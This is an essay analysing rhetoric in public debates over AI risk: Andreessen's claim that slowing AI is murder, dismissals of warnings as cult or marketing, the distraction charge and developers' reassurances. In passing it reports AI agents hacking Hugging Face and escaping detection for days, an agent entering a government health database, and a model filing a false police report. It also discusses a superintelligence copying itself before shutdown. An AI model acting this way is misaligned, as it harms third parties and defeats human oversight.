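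Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three groups present AI's path as predetermined, which leaves governments fewer options to consider. They examined only one text per group, and their description fits Andreessen rather poorly. He ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined," and his claim about murder requires something similar, because nobody could cause deaths by delaying AI if nobody could delay it. An accelerationist who makes that claim can consistently hold that AI will arrive eventually and that people can postpone it, but not that trying to slow it down is pointless.

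### The argument from lost benefits

Roughly 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that medicine may one day cure. If AI brings those cures forward, each year of delay means another year of deaths they could have prevented. Nobody can name these patients in advance, but the same is true of the people a safety rule would save. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them when something they approved kills people and seldom notices when something they blocked would have saved lives. Andreessen's nuclear example is fair, because coal smoke killed a great many people while power companies left reactors unbuilt.

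A delay can lead to more deaths than AI would have prevented during the delay itself. Suppose AI would save 1 million people in its first year and 2 million in every year after that. If it starts a year late, 1 million people die in the year it would have started. Another million die the following year, because AI then saves 1 million people instead of 2 million. After that the delay makes no difference. The total is 2 million deaths, the number AI would eventually prevent each year.

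Deciding whether the delay is worth it means comparing those deaths with the catastrophe it might prevent. Let *L* be the number of people AI would eventually save each year, *T* the delay in years, *N* the number a catastrophe would kill, and *d* the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of that catastrophe. The delay loses *LT* lives and saves *dN* lives on average, so it saves more lives than it loses if *d* is greater than *LT*/*N*. The figures below are invented, apart from the rough totals for yearly deaths and world population.

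| Lives AI would save each year | Deaths in the catastrophe | Reduction in risk at which a one-year delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 8 billion (everyone) | 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000 |
| 60 million (every death) | 8 billion (everyone) | 0.75 percentage points, or about 1 in 130 |
| 2 million | 80 million | 2.5 percentage points, or 1 in 40 |

So a year's delay that made extinction one percentage point less likely would be worth it even if AI would prevent every death in the world. The case for delay is much weaker if the catastrophe would kill 1 per cent of humanity.

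The formula uses *d*, the amount by which a delay reduces the chance that AI kills everyone, rather than the overall chance, which people argue about most. Someone who puts the overall chance at 10 per cent should still oppose a delay that developers would waste, because *d* would be zero, while someone who puts it at only 1 per cent should support a delay that would halve it. Accelerationists could therefore argue that waiting won't make AI any safer, without having to show that it is safe.

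Waiting might even make the world more dangerous. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, accepts that delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment. But it also postpones the protection a superintelligence could provide against other existential threats, such as engineered diseases. If a year's delay lowered the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points and raised the other risks by 0.08, the net reduction of 0.02 points would be equivalent to saving 1.6 million lives, fewer than the 2 million lost because of the delay. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined.

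*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a more elaborate calculation for a year of science as a whole. It weighs the benefits against the danger of a future "time of perils" and estimates the level of danger at which the two cancel out. That level is only about 17 per cent higher if the perils begin in 15 years instead of next year, so uncertainty about when they start has little effect on the result.

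The calculations above include only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Andreessen can hardly treat it as irrelevant, since he wants a population of 50 billion and settlements on other planets. If future people are counted, a reduction in risk far smaller than 1 in 4,000 would justify delay.

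It also matters which benefits a rule would delay, because only those belong in *L*. A rule requiring companies to test their most powerful general models before release would not necessarily delay a program that reads X-rays.

### The five questions

Andreessen is open about his identity and his financial interest in AI. He ends the June essay by praising AI engineers and saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back as many of them as we can."

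The sentence about deceleration is misleadingly incomplete because it mentions the lives that delay would cost but not those it might save. Gorin's doctor was selective in much the same way. Andreessen could reply that he had already argued in June that AI won't kill anyone, so there were no such lives to mention. That reply is consistent, but it makes the accusation of murder depend on the comparison of AI to a toaster.

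Andreessen gives more reasons in the June essay than in the manifesto. They include an economic argument that a reader can look up, that machines don't destroy jobs overall because cheaper goods create new demand. The manifesto instead lists "patron saints" to read "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations," including Adam Smith, a pseudonymous Twitter account and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. The post *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* complains that the manifesto is framed to negate disagreement and fact-checking. That complaint overstates the problem, since some of the manifesto's claims are specific enough to check, but the manifesto gives no evidence for its claim about AI and murder.

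### Guilt about delay

Under Noggle's norms, an emotion should rest on true beliefs, and guilt rests on the belief that one has done something wrong. If an official leaves the application for an effective heart drug in a drawer for a year because she can't be bothered to read it, and patients die, she ought to feel guilty. Suppose instead that she holds the drug back for two months to check its safety, because several people in the trial had liver failure. Patients may die then too, and she may be very sorry about them. But if the check was reasonable, she has no reason to feel guilty, even if the drug turns out to be safe.

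A legislator who votes for AI safety tests could be in either position, depending on whether the tests are worth the wait. Andreessen doesn't try to work out whether they are. He guilt-trips supporters of delay by asking them to feel like murderers before he has shown that they are making a mistake. He could defend that guilt as deserved only if he had shown that delay was immoral.

Even if delaying AI costs lives, "murder" is the wrong word for it. Murder usually involves an intent to kill, and a legislator who delays AI is trying to prevent deaths. If failing to prevent a death were murder, an investor who backed a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine would also be a murderer.

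In Andreessen's defense, readers expect a manifesto to exaggerate, and he may well mean every word, in which case Noggle would not call him a manipulator. People also tend to overlook the victims of caution. By Noggle's rule about attention, a writer improves readers' judgment by making them notice those victims, as long as he doesn't distract them from the people caution might save.

### Enemies, decels and deniers

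Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas," and he invites people who hold those ideas to become his allies, which few polemicists do. But his enemies soon include an expert worldview that is "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable," and "unelected" is a complaint about people. He describes deceleration as a "nihilistic wish" for, among other things, "more suffering and death," which is not what people who ask for safety tests want. He also attributes his opponents' opinions to resentment, bitterness and rage, which doesn't answer a reader who is worried about AI.

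Most people seem to risk little by disagreeing with Andreessen. A critic at 404 Media accused him of fighting a straw man and expected people to respond with "decel," an insult for those who want to slow technology down, but published the piece anyway. According to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen permanently blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel wrote a reply with counterarguments. Andreessen is entitled to block anyone, but the block fits poorly with the manifesto's praise of "free discourse." A start-up founder who hopes for money from Andreessen's firm probably has more reason to keep quiet than a journalist does.

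His critics use scorn too, as in Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, uses a label more often given to people who reject the evidence for climate change or the Holocaust. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, so the label groups people who hold a defensible opinion with people who deny established facts. Anyone who objects to "decel" as an unfair way to silence people should object to "denier" for the same reason. The article's summary also includes the advice "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively," which it bases on recent reports of AI's destructive power.

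### Gambling with everyone's lives

Opponents of the AI companies make their own version of the murder claim when they say developers are gambling with everyone's lives. Andreessen uses nearly the same words when he accuses cautious experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives." The swap test is to check whether a reader who resents one of these accusations has any good reason to accept the other.

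The gambling claim deserves somewhat gentler treatment, because the charge is recklessness, which is less serious than murder, and because developers' own beliefs can support it. Thompson asks why people at AI companies are building something they think could destroy the world. Someone who takes a risk like that for others without asking them is gambling in the ordinary sense of the word.

The companies also stand to gain a great deal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says they are racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that even Anthropic, which wants a slowdown, is preparing to sell shares to the public. Andreessen has a reply in the manifesto, where he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. But the public would also bear nearly all the losses from a catastrophe.

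Patients who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it either. The usual answer is that developers would be creating a new danger, while people who delay AI only fail to remove an old one. But Andreessen calls delay murder, which treats letting people die as equivalent to killing them, so he can't easily ignore the deaths that developers risk causing. By his standard, a company that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people is responsible for 8 million deaths on average, four times as many as result from a year's delay in the first row of the table.

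A campaigner who accuses developers of gambling can be just as one-sided as Andreessen. If she gives no idea of the odds and never mentions the people AI might save, her audience can't tell whether the gamble is a bad one. If she calls the developers murderers, that is no more excusable than his charge of murder.

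## Calling warnings a cult, science fiction or marketing

Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster is a weak argument, but it is about AI. Many people who dismiss warnings of catastrophe instead talk about the people giving the warnings.

Some critics of AI warnings use dismissive labels, others allege a motive, and others say the warnings do harm. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) calls people who expect a catastrophe "doomers" and says their worries divert attention to "science fiction." David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 14 October 2025). Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argued in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*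 (6 July 2026) that apocalyptic talk about AI may be making political violence worse.

Listeners learn nothing about AI from a label such as "cult." A speaker's motive can be a reason to distrust what they say. A warning's harmful effects can be a reason to phrase it differently or even to keep quiet, but they don't affect whether it is true.

### Doomers, prophets and science fiction

"Doomer" is a dismissal when someone uses it in place of a reply, but it isn't always an insult. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses "doomer" and "boomer" as shorthand for the two sides of the argument.

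Comparisons to religion are also common. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the Washington Post quoted critics in 2023 who said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research." In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan calls technology executives "prophets" and likens the theory of superintelligence to medieval theology, calling the theory brilliant but disconnected from how AI systems developed. He also grants that this abstract work clarified questions about control that later proved useful.

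Koçak and her colleagues used language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, from 2018 to March 2026. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with an average of 5.85 against 5.47. This doesn't answer O'Sullivan, because medieval theologians also argued at length.

More usefully, they found that about 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements about extinction were over what causes what, another 26 per cent were over forecasts, and only 11 per cent were over values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests may not be typical, but calling Yampolskiy a cultist would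 not settle either question.

"Science fiction" can be shorthand for the factual claim that nobody has seen AI do the things people fear. El Louadi made that claim explicitly in November 2025, writing that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness" or misalignment that was lethal and could not be fixed. This was a proper argument, but later events have weakened it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits against the leading AI companies, opens with the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It also cites press reports that an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database and that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

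An AI that breaks out of a test and attacks a stranger's computers is no longer science fiction. However, the plaintiffs chose incidents that suit their case, and none came close to killing everyone.

### Sacks on Anthropic, Altman on Mythos

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Sacks seems to have meant that Anthropic was scaring legislators into passing rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

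He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. 404 Media quotes Clark as calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. He calls the attack "perplexing" in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Clark's language is open to criticism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative agents intuitively vivid, and Clark's image of a fairy-tale creature is vivid. But Sacks didn't explain what was wrong with Clark's argument, and his quoted remarks contain no evidence of a strategy.

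Such evidence could come from the bills that Anthropic supports, since anyone can read them and work out who would have to pay for them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) points out that licensing and expensive compliance procedures can favour established companies, depending on how legislators design them. A law that required every start-up to buy a $1 million audit would support Sacks's suspicion, whereas one that applied only to the developers of the largest models would burden Anthropic and spare most start-ups. Sacks also has a financial interest, because he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists invest in start-ups, so if such an interest were enough to refute Clark, it would refute Sacks as well.

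Sam Altman made a similar accusation in April 2026, after Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and let only selected organisations use it. The trade newsletter Shopifreaks reported in *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) that Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing." He compared it to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them and then offering to sell them a bomb shelter "for $100 million." He said OpenAI would lean towards releasing its models more widely.

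Altman may well be right that the warning was good for business, but a warning can be good marketing and also true. Outsiders with access to Mythos, such as Firefox's developers, could test this one by seeing what the model did. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers and has issued warnings himself. Abrams quotes him telling a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

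### When a motive is evidence

Suppose a company announces that its new model is dangerous, and outsiders can't examine it. Before the announcement, you thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the model was dangerous. If companies issue such warnings for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, the announcement should raise your estimate to 80 per cent.

Now suppose that warnings attract customers, so companies with harmless models issue them as often as companies with dangerous ones. The announcement is then no evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 50 per cent. The motive can make a warning uninformative, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Your estimate should fall below 50 per cent only if companies with harmless models warn more often.

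The same calculation applies to reassurance. If a company would call its model safe regardless of its test results, its claim is not evidence of safety, though the model may still be safe.

A speaker's motive matters less when people who don't share it agree. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk along with the heads of AI companies. Academics may have motives too. O'Sullivan thinks young researchers turn to superintelligence because it offers money and prestige, which could affect what they study even if they are sincere.

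A warning is also more credible if the speaker gives something up for it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, left Google partly so that he could criticise the company freely. Anthropic lost time in a race it says is close when it delayed for six weeks in November. Both could be wrong about AI, but a wish for sales alone doesn't explain what they did.

A speaker's motive matters much less once they have given an argument that others can check. If an accountant who hates his employer shows you that the company's books don't add up, you can check the addition yourself.

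### The tobacco comparison

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that follows automated decision-making, has published a fuller version of the motive charge. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York after scientists had found evidence against smoking. The executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and "More research is needed" became their mantra. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril says experts for Meta and YouTube used the same defence in court in March 2026, against claims that the companies had designed addictive products.

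He argues that AI companies talk about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and that they present themselves as the only ones able to control what they have built. By contrast, he points out, even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe.

Most of his evidence is about timing. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months after that, she was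 pushing to weaken much of the Act.

The broken moratorium is a fair point against the executives who signed. The rest has a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and gave officials a good reason to revise what they had written in 2016 and 2021. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives made the plan at a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

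His comparison with tobacco also suggests the best reply. Cigarette companies cast doubt on the danger because a frightened public would have demanded laws, and AI companies have the same reason to keep people calm. Swoboda and colleagues make this point, noting that tobacco and energy executives typically minimised risks. They think exaggerating future dangers would be a risky strategy for AI companies, because it would probably lead to more regulation now.

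Much of the AI industry behaves as the tobacco industry did. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Leading the Future's other donors have paid for campaigns against regulation. If talk of extinction were the industry's most successful strategy, these companies and investors would be unlikely to spend so much to stop the laws it inspires.

Kayser-Bril's charge is more convincing against particular companies. A company could warn about superintelligence in 2035 while lobbying against a law on deepfakes today. A critic could detect this by comparing the company's speeches with its position on rules that would cost it money this year.

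Luccioni and LaCroix make a related complaint about the July hack, that talk of "rogue" AI recast OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks of the technology. Some warnings do have this problem, but whoever gives them can easily fix it by saying which company ran the agents and what it failed to do.

### Three popular counterarguments

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three arguments that critics of existential risk often make in the media, and tested each premise. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which may affect how readers judge the paper, though they can check its reasoning for themselves.

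The Distraction Argument begins by claiming that talk about extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies keep the discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The argument is that if such talk does all this, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

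For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction was the cause, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They also found that politicians were working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs between present and future risks are possible.

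According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice. Society already has good reasons to reduce these, so it need not spend much on studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better. But finding out which human failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios. A defender could reply that every possible disaster comes down to human failings, but that would make the argument trivial, because it would apply to any technology and give no guidance about AI.

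According to the Checkpoints Argument, people would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could refuse to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues think this first checkpoint is the most promising, but developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could get resources by hacking or copy itself before anyone switched it off.

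That last reply assumes an extraordinarily capable machine, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that one is possible. The events of 2026 are a more concrete reason for caution. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to wipe them out. He has since become more worried. According to the nonprofits' lawsuit, OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped in July.

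The frailty and checkpoint arguments may be wrong, but they are not smears, because they are about AI and what people can do about it. The same is true of sceptical arguments based on evidence, such as those Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make in *AI as Normal Technology*.

### Testing the distraction charge

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction charge on 10,800 people in three online experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

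Each participant read five news headlines with their opening lines, except in the control group, which read none. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

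The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The capability rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses. If attention to one danger crowded out the other, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

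One result does give the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third and largest experiment didn't replicate this, finding a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction that could easily have been chance.

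Reading a few alarming headlines doesn't seem to make people stop caring about deepfakes. The paper's title overstates this finding, because the experiments couldn't test the effect of years of coverage, and the participants weren't deciding how to spend a research budget or a parliament's time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar criticism, noting that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still open questions.

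O'Sullivan's better evidence is about institutions. He notes that Joe Biden's executive order on AI placed its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that Biden's order also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Both descriptions are accurate. To show that concern about extinction distracts from present harms, a critic would need to find a measure against those harms that officials dropped or delayed because they were working on extinction risk.

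### Do warnings cause violence?

Prosecutors say that a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It hit an outside gate, and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors also allege that he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. He was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction," according to the criminal complaint quoted by Fortune (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the document included names and addresses of AI executives.

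Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), she calls the case "a property crime at best." Prosecutors respond that Altman and a security guard were present and in danger, according to The Next Web (2026).

Abrams is more certain about the cause of the attack than the court case justifies. Moreno-Gama said on a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end the human race, and Abrams writes that this mindset led him to attack Altman. She also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader had come to see AI as a threat and violence as a way to stop it.

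Moreno-Gama's fear of extinction probably helps explain his choice of target, because few people without strong views on AI would carry a list of AI executives. It is less clear whether that fear made him violent, particularly if he was psychotic. Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times, and tens of millions of people evidently hold such beliefs without attacking anybody.

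People are also angry at AI companies for reasons other than extinction risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, treats the attack as part of a wider backlash. The Next Web mentions seven families who are suing OpenAI because, their lawyers say, ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach." Luccioni and LaCroix describe activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and graffiti at an AI institute in Montréal that read "BURN THE DATA CENTERS." If campaigners talked only about present harms, some people would still be angry enough to damage property.

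Inciting violence means urging people towards it, and a forecast that AI may kill everyone doesn't do that. But Abrams does think AI leaders must be open about the risks, and she approves of Dario Amodei's call for a "sober, fact-based" discussion.

This is a reasonable request, because the same estimate can be expressed in very different language. A campaigner might say, "I think there is a one in ten chance that this kills us all, and this bill would reduce it." Or she might say, "These men are going to murder your children." The first version is still frightening, but it gives a frightened listener something lawful to do. The second presents a risk as a certainty and gives an unstable listener someone to blame.

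Abrams goes too far when she concludes that the discussion must rest on "facts and not fear," since facts can be frightening. By Noggle's norms, someone who makes an audience calmer than the evidence supports has misled it. It is fair to ask campaigners to drop the word "murder," but unfair to ask them to say the risk is one in a hundred when they believe it is one in ten.

The request should also apply to people who want AI to go faster. Abrams's own examples include the investor Peter Thiel, who lectured in 2025 about a "luddite antichrist" and a possible Armageddon, casting people who resist technology as the villains. Andreessen's claim that blocking AI is a form of murder could also give an unstable reader someone to hate. Anyone who blames AI warnings for the attack on Altman's home should object to this language too.

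### The five questions

Sacks's accusation is misleadingly incomplete, because he asserts a strategy without giving the evidence for it. Kayser-Bril's article also leaves out something important, the money that AI companies and investors spend on fighting regulation. But he, like El Louadi, gives dates and events that a reader can look up. Altman's joke about the bomb shelter contains little to check, although Mythos's abilities can be checked.

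None of these speakers hides who he is. Sacks and Altman have obvious interests in the matter, and their audiences can allow for them.

These messages mostly encourage suspicion and contempt. Suspicion is appropriate when an executive makes a claim about a model that nobody else can test, but less so when the argument is public. Contempt would be appropriate if the case for worrying about AI were ridiculous, but then its critics would probably have better counterarguments than the three that Swoboda and colleagues examined.

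These dismissals do worst on penalising dissent, because a label puts pressure on people who haven't yet said anything. For example, a civil servant who has read about the July hack and thinks a safety bill is sensible may keep quiet if her colleagues call people who say so doomers, even if none of them has given her a reason to change her mind. The word became more damaging in April, when Fortune's headline over a report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) called Moreno-Gama, who is charged with attempted murder, an "AI doomer," a label also applied to Hinton.

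Charges about motive can silence people more thoroughly, because critics can make one against anybody. An executive who warns about AI can be accused of wanting publicity, a professor of wanting grants, and a campaigner of wanting donations. A critic who accepts all these charges cannot learn of a real danger from anyone.

Sacks's accusation carried extra weight because he worked for the White House. Clark responded that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week after the accusation, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei had rebutted it and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Both men may have been sincere, but a company afraid of its government would probably have answered much the same way. Anthropic kept warning about AI, though a start-up that depended on a federal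 contract might have stopped.

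## Developers' statements that AI is safe and under control

People who dismiss AI warnings usually know less about the newest models than the companies that build them. A company that says its AI is safe has seen test results and incident records that the public hasn't, so listeners have more reason to believe it but are less likely to notice if it leaves something out.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

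In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He expects robots that can build other robots, and discoveries by 2035 that are hard to imagine today. But he thinks living through this will probably feel "impressive but manageable," and says that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, by fasterplease, treats the essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade, and says the persuasion begins with the title.

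Nearly 600,000 people have read Altman's essay, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), which sums up its thesis as "AI is all upside." That summary isn't quite fair, because Altman writes that whole classes of jobs will go away, that a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm, and that "some things will go really wrong." But he pairs each warning with a reassurance in the same sentence, saying that the world will get much richer, that a small new capability can have a "hugely positive impact," and that people will learn and adapt quickly.

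Altman's plan for safety begins with solving the alignment problem, which he defines as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what humanity really wants over the long term. After that, he wants superintelligence to become cheap and widely available. If he means this order seriously, it commits OpenAI to withholding superintelligence until it has that guarantee, but he says only that the best path "might be something like" this. He doesn't explain how anyone would recognise a solution, or what OpenAI would do if it learned to build superintelligence before finding one. thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks Altman for publishing his thoughts and then asks how on earth he proposes to solve alignment.

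Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. Eli Lifland, the forecaster who later modelled Anthropic's delay, replied that he worried more about being unable to give a superintelligence any chosen goal. Jeffrey Ladish, whose reply thezvi also quotes, thought Altman was aiming for the right thing but was "wildly optimistic" about achieving it. The choice of example matters because it is so mild, a problem most readers have experienced without serious harm.

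Altman never mentions extinction or losing control of AI, although he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. His statement that "people are capable of adapting to almost anything" is reassuring if the worst outcome is unemployment, but thezvi compares some of the possible outcomes to decapitation, which nobody can adapt to. Altman didn't have to say that extinction was likely, but a reader new to the subject wouldn't learn here that he had ever taken the possibility seriously.

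Altman's main argument that progress will be gentle is that the future always looks vertical and the past flat on an exponential curve, though "it's one smooth curve." The mathematics is right. If ability doubles every year, no date on the curve is special. But a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. If a river rises ten centimetres an hour against a three-metre flood wall, the town behind it stays dry for 30 hours and then floods. Altman also suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month, which makes "manageable" a surprising description. If a legislature took two years to pass a safety law, AI would do 20 years' worth of research in that time at the slower rate and 240 years' worth at the faster one.

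Other parts of the essay hold up well. Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and by January of that year AI models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, close to an outside estimate of 0.3 from the research group Epoch. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI reach so far into the future that hardly anyone can verify them now. This applies to Altman's remarks about jobs in a thousand years, but not to his forecasts for 2026 and 2027. He gives no dates or figures for AI's safety.

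He appears to believe what he wrote. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, he was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that he had thought about "what is the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade. On Noggle's view, a sincere essay like this isn't manipulation, even if it is too calm.

### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

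In 2020 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, wrote that "Good regulatory frameworks will consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability." In February 2025 he wrote that "Successful policy addresses risks, without stymying innovation, progress and the positive impacts." Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, puts the two sentences side by side to illustrate how executives' language has changed. The later sentence is hard to disagree with, and it commits Google to nothing, because Pichai names no risk in it and Google could object that almost any rule stymies innovation.

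In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI, drawing on Waldman's earlier account of how technology companies talk about privacy. Waldman thought their idea of privacy was so narrow that they could "honestly say they care about privacy and still do little" to protect it. The meaning of "safety" is at least as flexible. A company that calls its AI safe may mean that its chatbot won't swear at children, while its audience understands that the company could control a superintelligence.

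In Pichai's defence, he was writing for a summit, and Google publishes safety tests of its models elsewhere. A general statement does little harm unless people accept it in place of the details.

In 2024, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called for "technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms" to keep AI under society's control. He presented this as a goal and didn't claim that the mechanisms already existed, so a reader could agree with him and still be worried.

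Amodei's assurance in November 2026 that no safety incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay could also leave a hurried reader thinking that nothing had gone wrong. He was ruling out incidents as the cause of the delay, not denying that any had occurred. The false report to the Philadelphia police reportedly came from an Anthropic model. Amodei was hardly hiding the dangers, though, since he was arguing for a slowdown.

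Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the August edition's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. For at least that section, readers have an outside assessment as well as the company's own.

### Fourteen texts by seven executives

Héctor Pérez-Urbina, of the University of Cambridge, studied how far AI's most powerful executives believe in what he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to complicated social problems. He listed 19 executives and investors with power over how companies fund, build and use AI, and found 32 blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. From these he chose 14, two each by Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Pichai, Suleyman and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He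 collected the texts in March 2025, so they don't include *The Gentle Singularity*, which was published three months later.

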